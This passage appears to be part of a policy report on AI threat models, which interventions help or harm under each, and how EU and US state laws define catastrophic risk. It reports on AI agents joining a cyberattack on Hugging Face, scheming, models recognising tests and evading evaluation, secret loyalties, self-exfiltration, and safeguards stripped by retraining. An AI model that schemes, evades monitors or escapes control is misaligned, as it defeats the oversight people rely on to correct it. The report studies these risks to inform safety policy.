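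The groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction an extraordinary claim. The worried group thought more intelligent species had often driven others to extinction, so they considered it extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside a superior intelligence. As Vox pointed out, disagreements about such assumptions are harder to settle than disagreements about the next few years. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

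One reader suggested that this is because anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects history to continue. Another reader thought this explanation was probably right, but replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to convince people with good forecasting records. The reply is partly persuasive, but superforecasters earned their records on near-term events, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

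The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, but the agents involved weren't trying to copy themselves or avoid shutdown. It would be worth asking the participants whether the attack has changed their minds.

### Mapping the arguments of people who never met

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same kind of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to analyse interviews from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. Each premise was a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential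 risk to find the premises on which they first differed.

Of the basic disagreements found in 7,477 pairs, about 40% were over cause and effect, about 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts, and only 11% over values. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to restrain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI will keep modifying itself and that humanity will get no second chance. Their disagreements about takeoff and about whether people could recover from a failure are disagreements about threat models. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companionship, though that sample was too small to be sure.

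These results fit the forecasting experiment, but the method could easily underestimate conflicts over values. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. All the arguments came from guests on one podcast, who may have had reasons for their opinions that they didn't give. Koçak and colleagues also tuned their instructions to these interviews and models, so anyone applying the method elsewhere would have to adjust them. The method also has no separate category for trust. If a guest doubts that governments will act in time, the models would probably classify that doubt as a forecast or a claim about cause and effect.

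### What opponents can agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in a guide to *AI as Normal Technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. But in November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft. In July 2025 he had attended a workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

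The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build them in a laboratory, because they think AI would first need long experience of the real world. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Since both sides expected much the same before strong AGI, the next few years may not show who is right. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem. The two sides also agreed that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool that couldn't work by itself for long, but this already looks doubtful because it doesn't describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face well.

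The *AI 2027* group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that alignment is unsolved and that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both groups opposed letting current systems control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret. But the *AI 2027* group thought solving alignment would be essential for strong AGI because other controls would eventually fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor had more confidence in those controls.

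In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also look for goals that opponents could share. They argue that people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers must remain stable enough to allow this. Opponents can easily accept such broad goals but still disagree when they have to decide how fast AI should advance.

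Audits and whistleblower protection are specific enough to write into law, and people with nearly opposite threat models support both. Someone who opposes these measures is therefore more likely to be worried about cost, trade secrets or government power than to have a different theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Opponents of an indefinite halt, by contrast, might change their minds if they became convinced that alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

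## Which interventions help in one scenario and do harm in another?

An intervention that helps in one scenario may do nothing in another, or it may do harm there. A method for detecting lies in AI systems neither protects nor harms people who lose their jobs to honest ones. An army of robots that always obey their commander protects the country from robots with aims of their own, but it also lets the commander overthrow the government without persuading any soldiers to help. Someone who is unsure which threat model is correct can fund lie detection in case it helps, but needs to compare the danger of robots acting on their own aims with the danger of a coup before buying the obedient robots.

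The table gives rough judgements about five proposals that could lower risk in one scenario and raise it in another. "Lowers" and "raises" refer to risk in each scenario, and "either" means the direction depends on a further belief.

| Proposal | Sudden takeover | Visible failures | Many competing systems | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the leading developers | Either | Either | Lowers | Raises | Raises | Companies stop racing each other, but nobody can compete with the merged project or check it |
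| Release model weights openly | Raises | Either | Raises | Little effect | Lowers | More people can study and use the model, but nobody can recall it |
| Slow development early | Lowers | Either | Either | Lowers | Either | People gain time now but may have less later |
| Make AI obey its operator completely | Lowers | Lowers | Either | Little effect | Raises | The operator can always correct the AI, whatever the operator wants |
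| Hand decisions to AI that appears aligned | Raises | Either | Either | Raises | Either | A good AI may decide better than people, but people may be unable to remove a bad one |

### One project or several

If the West's leading AI companies merged, they would no longer have to race each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because governments could regulate the race instead and competition gives companies reasons to inspect each other's systems and publish safety research. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. But the proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI had not been adopted by the end of that year, so it is uncertain whether regulation could replace a merger.

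A merger could make the race with China better or worse. By pooling its members' chips, the project might gain a longer lead and use some of it for safety work. But China might merge its own companies in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project down, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause development. A single project would also have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more attractive target, and China would have especially strong reasons to attack it. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to protect powerful models from other thieves than from China.

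The danger of power concentration is clearer. No rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's wrongdoing, and no competitor would force it to sell its best AI to everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that nobody could reliably check the project's AI for secret loyalties (hidden aims that serve one person or a small group). Outsiders would know too little about the latest techniques, and the AI systems the project used to inspect it might share those loyalties.

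Supporters of a merger can answer that fewer projects mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would lose control. A single project, even if it were no more careful, would reduce this to 10%.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it warns against confidence in either direction. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger.

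The project could ease this conflict by doing only the initial training and safety testing, then sharing models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Separate companies share their AI to avoid losing customers, but a single project would share it only because of a rule, which its leaders might ignore once they had enough power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a collaboration between governments, which might make it harder for any one of them to change the rules alone. One note in this unfinished series tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable.

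### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets anyone with enough computing power run, study and change the model. This makes it harder for a few people to keep the most powerful AI for themselves, but easier for terrorists to obtain it. It would probably do little about gradual disempowerment, since people can lose their jobs to a free model as easily as to an expensive one.

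Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" treats exclusive access by one person or group as the most dangerous case, but it doesn't recommend publishing everything. It recommends wide access to AI that is good at planning and strategy, because most people could benefit from it. AI that is good at hacking would go first to those who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military AI. A company's employees and outside auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, so that executives couldn't secretly use it to create successor systems loyal to them.

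Sharing access this way keeps much of the protection against a coup and leaves the developer in control of the weights. A company can monitor its customers and withdraw its service, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. People who download a model can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or run it without the instructions and software that surround a developer's product. OpenAI credits safeguards outside the weights, like these instructions and software, with making its models much less likely to attack infrastructure.

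Openly releasing a model's weights can lower or raise the total risk, depending mainly on whether the model helps attackers more than defenders. Releasing a model that writes essays does little harm and lets more researchers look for its flaws. But if a model can find and exploit weaknesses in thousands of computer systems before their owners repair them, even a short delay could help. A developer could give defenders access for several months and then publish the weights, though this assumes that defenders can repair their systems in that time. If AI is an ordinary technology, keeping weights secret can itself do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

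### Slowing early

A slowdown now gives researchers and institutions more time to prepare, which helps if the takeoff will be fast whatever anyone does. The slowdown could do harm if unused resources accumulate in the meantime. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while the computing power available to developers doubles every year. The first training run after the ban could be four times as large as the last one before it, and developers would have no experience with the systems in between.

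One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a six-month pause before takeoff would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving during the pause while progress in algorithms stopped. On that estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless time during the takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time before it. Another reader thought takeoff time was ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both were right, the pause would gain the equivalent of 6 months of today's research and lose the equivalent of 30.

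A third reader used invented numbers to show how hurrying could either help or harm. If the technology itself makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, hurrying reduces humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If takeoff speed depends largely on spare computing power and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. So the disagreement is partly about how much of a later acceleration would come from resources developers had saved up.

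Events since 2023 have weakened part of the case for speed. Its supporters could say then that all the leading laboratories were Western, which would make it relatively easy to agree to slow down later. By late 2026, according to Amodei, Chinese developers were close behind. The argument also assumes that companies will use their lead to be cautious when it matters, but so far they have paused for only days or weeks. However, researchers can learn more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, which supports the claim that time for research is more valuable later.

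Governments could reduce the conflict by limiting the production of AI chips during a slowdown, so that developers don't stockpile them. One reader thought this would be easier than coordinating software companies, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain spread across several countries. Limiting chips wouldn't stop people from inventing better algorithms, though. And if only one country slows down, it may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

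### Complete obedience

Researchers who fear losing control of AI have good reason to make it obedient. In an interview with Wiblin, Max Harms proposed training AI to have only one objective, accepting human control, and no moral values of its own. Other approaches treat this acceptance, called corrigibility, as a constraint on an AI's other goals. MIRI's work on the shutdown button showed how easily those goals can give an AI a reason to get around the constraint.

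But obedience to an operator is dangerous if the operator wants to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. Forethought describes a country that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. Some of the robots carry out illegal orders. In another Forethought scenario, a company's managers reject ethical limits on an AI engineer because the limits would reduce productivity. The AI will do anything legal, which could include making the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive.

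Developers could instead train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a clause in Claude's constitution that tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A model that hesitates may still go ahead, as an OpenAI agent did when it joined the attack on Hugging Face.

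*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* presents a dilemma. An AI that can recognise a dictator, understand what its designers intended and decide when to disobey needs so much good judgement that people might as well let it govern. If it can't do these things, its refusals won't be reliable. The first part overstates how much judgement the AI needs, because recognising an order to arrest the parliament takes much less than running a country. But many steps towards a coup are harder to recognise, since some look like ordinary lobbying and the law may not forbid secret loyalties.

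An AI can refuse to help with a coup while still letting people shut it down and retrain it. This keeps most of the protection against misalignment, but a would-be dictator could then retrain it to obey. Developers would therefore need to divide control over retraining among several people and strictly limit access to versions without safeguards. Forethought suggests that AI should also alert independent people when someone asks for such help. Critics worry that training AI to act against its users makes scheming more likely and harder to notice.

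The better choice depends on how difficult alignment is. If it is very hard, every exception to obedience is another value that developers could get wrong. If it is fairly easy, the AI's owners may be more dangerous than the AI. One participant in the discussion of *AI character is a big deal* defended work on refusals because, they argued, alignment might well not be too difficult. The two dangers can also occur together. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other humans to control it, so a misaligned AI could take power from them.

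Refusals could reduce the risk of war between countries. *AI character is a big deal* describes a scenario in which two rival states negotiate a shared constitution for their AI systems and verify that both follow it. Each government then has less reason to attack the other's data centres, because it knows the other's AI won't help to depose it. Such an agreement requires a reliable way to verify what an AI will refuse to do, and nobody has one yet.

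### Handing decisions to AI that appears aligned

An AI with a good record might seem ready to run a company, an army or the next round of AI research. If it is aligned, refusing to put it in charge could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish, badly informed and slow. Putting it in charge would give it the power it was waiting for if it is scheming. In the gradual disempowerment account, handing over decisions is part of the danger even if the AI doesn't deceive anyone.

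The question is therefore how well an AI's good behaviour predicts what it will do with more power. Good test results are only weak evidence, because models can often recognise tests. One participant in the discussion of *Claude's new constitution* argued that developers have very little ability to inspect or steer Claude's preferences, and was more hopeful about making humans more intelligent, since they would keep their human preferences. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with strange motives might still be safe, just as image-recognition systems can be reliable in practice despite making mistakes no human would make. But the essay considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such an AI to turn down opportunities for power, and recommends moving quickly to a different arrangement if developers ever have to do so.

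An AI with no hidden aims could also be capable but unwise. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic judgement will fall dangerously behind its ability in mathematics and programming. Researchers can check a proof, but they have no similar test of whether an AI is right about what makes a future good. One response is to postpone such questions and keep the AI corrigible. Somebody must then decide who may correct it, which brings back the problem of obedience.

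People can avoid much of this conflict by delegating to AI the decisions they can check and take back. A company could let AI choose its suppliers for three months, compare the results with its managers' choices, and then decide whether to continue. This arrangement weakens if the managers leave or lose their skills, and it doesn't work for decisions nobody can reverse, such as giving an AI control of all the armed forces.

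### Solving the problems that leaders can see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) argues that even successful safety research can raise the risk. Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved, as with an AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons. A problem is "illegible" if it is so obscure or hard to understand that they may deploy the AI anyway. Solving the last legible problem could therefore remove their only reason to wait, even if illegible problems remain unsolved.

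Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful AI once it reliably refuses to help terrorists, which will take researchers six years to achieve. The AI has a second problem that leaders don't know about, which will take five years to solve. If extra researchers finish the first task in four years, leaders will deploy the AI a year before anyone has solved the second problem.

Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the need for philosophically competent AI and the possibility that better coordination among AI systems will concentrate power. He also criticises MIRI for concentrating on takeover by misaligned AI, because after a convincing solution to alignment, policymakers would no longer see a reason for the halt MIRI advocates, even though other dangers remained.

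Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for even obvious problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy an AI whether or not its visible problems are solved, solving them makes the AI safer without bringing its release forward. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits Dai's account somewhat better. The company resumed training after repairing the faults it had found, so the repairs were useful but also removed the immediate reason for the pause.

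The argument began with Dai's unease at hearing that Joseph Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader replied that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model over a poor document describing its intended behaviour, so without Carlsmith the same model would probably appear at the same time with a worse document. This is a good objection to applying Dai's argument to all visible problems, since only some of them delay deployment.

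Work on visible problems can also help with hidden ones. Dai himself mentions Paul Christiano's argument that researchers may need to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Another reader thought the best time to work on a problem might be just after it becomes visible, when researchers can reproduce it in experiments and test remedies. Research can also delay deployment by showing that a problem is harder than leaders believed, for instance if attackers keep defeating every new safeguard. But Wentworth replied to Dai that fixes for visible problems often make hidden ones worse. His main example was again training models on human ratings.

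Dai's argument is most convincing when a company would hold back a dangerous system until it had one particular fix. Researchers can reduce the harm by reporting what the fix leaves unsolved, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with their training against scheming.

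## Which interventions help in nearly every scenario?

Five measures help in most scenarios: protecting AI models from theft, letting outsiders test them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts in government, and building a verified ability to pause. But each could do harm in at least one scenario if companies or governments design it badly.

In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda distinguishes research that addresses a particular threat model from research that is "robustly good", meaning it seems useful in many scenarios. One of his examples is interpretability, which could help people detect deceptive models and, as Critch thought, cooperate with each other. Nanda admits that the case for such work tends to be less rigorous, though it is less likely to fail if one premise is wrong. He warns that "robustly good" is only a rough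 label and that such work could still do more harm than good.

A stricter test has two steps. The first is to name the mechanism by which a measure lowers risk in each scenario. Saying that more information is always useful isn't enough, because somebody has to be able to act on it. The second is to look for a scenario in which the measure does harm, and ask whether a better design would prevent it. The second step is harder because people who already like a measure will easily find ways it might help.

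The first step gives these mechanisms:

| Measure | Sudden takeover | Visible failures | Many competing systems | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Careless groups can't run the leader's AI | The developer can still withdraw a faulty model | Fewer copies run without an owner | Little effect | Outsiders can't steal the means for a coup |
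| Independent evaluation | Testers may find the danger before the AI can act | Testers find failures the developer missed | Testers can examine how different companies' agents interact | Auditors check whether people still make the decisions | Auditors look for secret loyalties |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Employees can warn of danger before any incident | Companies learn from each other's failures | An agency can connect harms that no single company sees | Small harms add up to a visible trend | Employees can expose their managers |
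| Technical expertise in government | Officials understand a warning in time | Rules address the failures that actually occur | Officials can set common standards for agents | The state depends less on AI companies for advice | Legislators can check what the executive does with AI |
| Verified ability to pause | Governments can stop the last dangerous step | Developers get time for repairs | Rivals can stop together | Laws get time to catch up | Nobody can secretly continue alone |

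### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and distribute the result. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with tricking a model through its prompts, which may make it misbehave for a while but doesn't give the attacker a permanently unrestricted copy. Much of the defence against theft is ordinary security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that companies give people access to the weights only while they need it, and that a dedicated team watch for unusual use. The paper recommends these precautions to prevent misuse and protect intellectual property, but they would also obstruct an AI that tried to copy itself out of the company.

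Stopping a determined state is much harder. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that attackers only need to succeed once and that the Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He still considers model weights a good target for protection.

Protecting models from theft achieves less if most of the cost of AI lies in running them rather than training them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training stays at roughly the scale of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computing power to run each model. A thief would still have to pay to run the model and would save only the training cost, which falls about fourfold each year. Stealing a model that cost $100 million to train would save only about $6 million two years later. The cost of running the model matters less to a thief who needs only a few copies,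 such as a terrorist group. Protection also helps for only a limited time if openly available models are close behind. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, cites estimates that they trail by 3 to 12 months.

In these cases, protection merely helps less, but it could also do harm by encouraging a race, as *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out. Suppose a government values each month as the only owner of AGI at 1 unit, and could guarantee victory by racing, at a loss of 5 units. If its rival would steal the model after a month, winning is worth 1 unit and the race isn't worthwhile. If security would preserve a 12-month lead, winning is worth 12 units and the race is worthwhile. The post calls this effect plausible rather than likely, and *AI Security Priorities* expects theft to make races worse. Both effects are possible.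 Security gives the leader time for safety work, while also increasing everyone's incentive to take the lead.

Protecting a model can also help a small group hold power, because it keeps the model away from everyone except the people who control it. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* describes how, once armies widely use fully autonomous weapons, a group with advanced hacking abilities could disable some and seize others during a constitutional crisis. It argues that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, makes this danger seem much nearer. Companies can reduce the danger by applying their security rules to executives too.

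Another objection, from people who favour open models, is that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect its safeguards if the developer lets customers retrain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards by retraining both Llama-2, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are secret. But preventing theft is useful even to someone who hasn't decided whether open models are dangerous, because a developer can still publish protected weights later but can't recall stolen ones.

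### Evaluation and reporting

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but a model that passes their tests may still be dangerous. The Singapore Consensus notes that the worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It describes a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. It also reports that Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

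If a scheming AI passes a safety evaluation, a cautious company or government could deploy it sooner than it would have without the result. Evaluation then does harm in the scenario where people most need it to work. Testers can reduce this danger by reporting what they couldn't rule out, and regulators can do so by treating a pass as permission for limited use instead of proof of safety.

Independent evaluation can also conflict with protecting weights, since every outsider with access to a model is another person who might leak the weights. One solution is a secure system in which testers can't copy the weights and the company can't see exactly which tests they run. The Singapore Consensus says such methods are known to be possible, but researchers still have to decide how much access each test needs, and engineers have to build the systems.

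Incident reporting works even when nobody knows what to test for. Competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data because a crash damages confidence in all of them. Reports can also reveal gradual harms. The Singapore Consensus cites a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered it. Whistleblower protection helps when managers know about a problem but don't report it. It matters most in a sudden takeover, because an employee can warn people before any incident occurs.

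Publishing an account of how agents escaped from a test environment helps other companies that run similar environments, but it also helps anyone trying to break into them. A later model trained on the published report could learn what its monitors look for. Companies could report such details confidentially to an agency and publish them after fixing the flaws. Some laws now require companies to report incidents. If these laws punish companies for what they find, companies can avoid having anything to report by not looking. Penalties should therefore be heavier for concealing an incident than for having one.

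### Expertise and the ability to pause

Evaluations and incident reports achieve little if nobody in government understands them. Supporters of *AI 2027* and of *AI as Normal Technology* both wanted more technical expertise in government. But expertise also makes a government better at using AI against its citizens. A commenter on Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups described, without endorsing it, a "cynical world" in which leaders who fear a coup install their own allies to supervise AI companies. Another replied that this would be carrying out a coup before someone else did. Experts who work only for the head of government could increase the risk of such abuse. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors can check the executive's claims if they have experts too.

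A verified ability to pause is different from a pause, which can help in one scenario and do harm in another. The ability requires a way to confirm that others have stopped. Special hardware could certify who is running which AI system, where, and with how much computing power, without revealing the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also discusses logging training runs and limiting the computing power for unlogged work. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that controls access to a model's weights could let countries verify each other's promises about how they deploy it. Engineers still need to make these tools efficient and install them in data centres.

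Whoever controls such a switch could use it to shut down a political opponent's AI or a foreign rival's. Requiring several parties to agree prevents this but makes the switch slower to use. Suppose five countries each hold a key, and each has an independent 80% chance of responding within a day of a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that enough of them respond within a day is 33%. If any three are enough, it rises to 94%, though three countries could then conspire against the other two. People who expect a sudden takeover will therefore want to require fewer keys than people who fear power concentration.

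### Does it matter whether the attacker is human?

Safety researchers usually distinguish misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment. Richard Ngo's 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, proposed dropping this distinction. As AI systems become agents, a person misuses one by telling it to carry out a task autonomously. From then on, the danger looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the task itself.

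Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring an AI requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. A model that behaves well until it sees a chance to take over is similar to one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change its behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems raise the same problem as jailbreaking, where a person writes an input to make a model ignore its safeguards.

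He suggests thinking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Defenders usually don't need to know who is in charge. Hugging Face, for instance, contained the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and the same defences would have worked against human hackers. Measures like these are robust because they block a route to power regardless of who tries to use it.

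But Ngo also argues that the size of the attacker can reverse which policy makes sense. Someone worried about terrorists building biological weapons may want to keep AI models secret, while someone worried about a foreign army building the same weapons may want open models, because the army will have AI anyway and defenders need it too. Similarly, protecting model weights works against a thief, a disloyal employee or an escaping AI, but not against the people who legitimately control the model.

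The proposal also leaves out some threat models. In the gradual disempowerment account, people may lose influence without anyone grabbing power, and a faulty AI can cause an accident without belonging to a coalition. Even in an attack, the difference between humans and AI matters afterwards, because the threat of prison can deter a human conspirator, while developers can retrain or delete an AI.

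### Where expert groups agree

Two international documents published in 2026 show how far experts agree. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarises evidence about advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text, so the panel's involvement doesn't mean those governments endorsed it.

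The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, identifies several that recur across risks as different as biological weapons, child abuse images and loss of control. Among them are secure outside evaluation, shared incident reporting, and hardware that can verify commitments, which match three of the five measures here. The list draws on the *International AI Safety Report* and similar work. A draft went to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a conference in May 2026, and comments led to several revisions. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies.

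The agreement partly reflects how the writers chose what to include. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), looked for research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". The 2026 edition excludes policy research. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* reports that a speaker at a summit discussion described this as deliberate. Neither document could therefore have recommended a halt or a single national project, however many contributors supported one.

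The two documents also don't independently confirm each other, since one draws on the other and Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. But the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* included people with very different threat models, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, Kasirzadeh, and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They could agree on much of the evidence while disagreeing about what to do.

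The Singapore Consensus provides some evidence for the first step of the robustness test, because it explains how the same measures help with different dangers. It provides less for the second. It highlights research that competitors can share with little downside, but the downside it has in view is mainly the risk of helping a competitor, not the risk of harm if another threat model is true. It does consider such harm in places, warning for example that methods for supervising very capable AI could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Its contributors disagreed about which priorities should come first.

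### Are these measures too weak?

Someone who expects a sudden takeover could accept all five measures and still think they leave the main problem unsolved. If catastrophe were otherwise certain, and audits and incident reports prevented it one time in ten, they would be well worth having, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 90%. When almost everyone accepts a measure, that may be partly because it doesn't force any company to stop.

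The Singapore Consensus gives this objection some support. It says that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without strong policies, and that researchers had for years predicted some prominent recent incidents and known how to mitigate them. OpenAI likewise failed to act on warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, people needed a stronger reason to act on what they knew.

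Even so, stronger action often depends on these measures. Governments are unlikely to agree to a halt they can't verify, and officials can't decide when to use an off switch without evidence they understand. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Evaluation and reporting ease it by producing evidence sooner, except when an AI hides its aims.

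Of the five interventions, only the verified ability to pause could directly stop a dangerous project, but it is also the hardest to build and among the easiest to abuse. Politicians who adopt the other four may wrongly consider the problem solved. Governments can make this less likely by deciding which test results or incidents would trigger a pause before anyone knows whose model will trigger one.

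## Which threat models do governments act on, and why?

Governments act mainly on threats that could do enormous harm in a single incident. By December 2026, the European Union's code for the most advanced AI models and the laws of three American states all covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. None specifically required companies to assess a gradual loss of human influence. Lawmakers find a sudden disaster easier to define, and all three states define it the same way. The cost to industry probably affected how strict the rules are more than which threats they cover.

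### What the legal texts cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers would ban training. Companies that develop such models and earn over $500 million a year must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

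- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act originally defined the harm differently from California's law, but lawmakers adopted California's definition in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois then passed SB 315 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

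The European code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available from the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that companies must always assess. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

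| Threat | EU code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them | Attacks by a model without meaningful human supervision |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades control and causes mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
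| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people | Not named |
| Conflict or collusion among AI systems | A possible source of other risks | Not named |
| Gradual harms | Economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power are examples for companies to consider | Outside the definition, which requires a single incident |

The differences matter most for loss of control. Suppose a model copies itself to servers abroad and nobody can delete it, but it hasn't yet harmed anyone. Under the European definition, this already counts as loss of control. In California, the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the escape becomes reportable only once it hurts someone or causes catastrophic damage.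 Theft of a model's weights is also reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

OpenAI might not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under this definition, because the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. The state laws do cover models that companies use only internally, like the one that caused most of the damage in July. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

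The state definitions also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". This limits how well they cover power concentration, since a president could use AI to weaken legislatures and courts without breaking a law. An illegal coup would count only if the model committed one of the listed acts and caused enough harm in one incident.

California's law was in force by December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three, only Illinois's law requires annual independent audits. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these audits begin in 2028.

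### How official emphasis has changed

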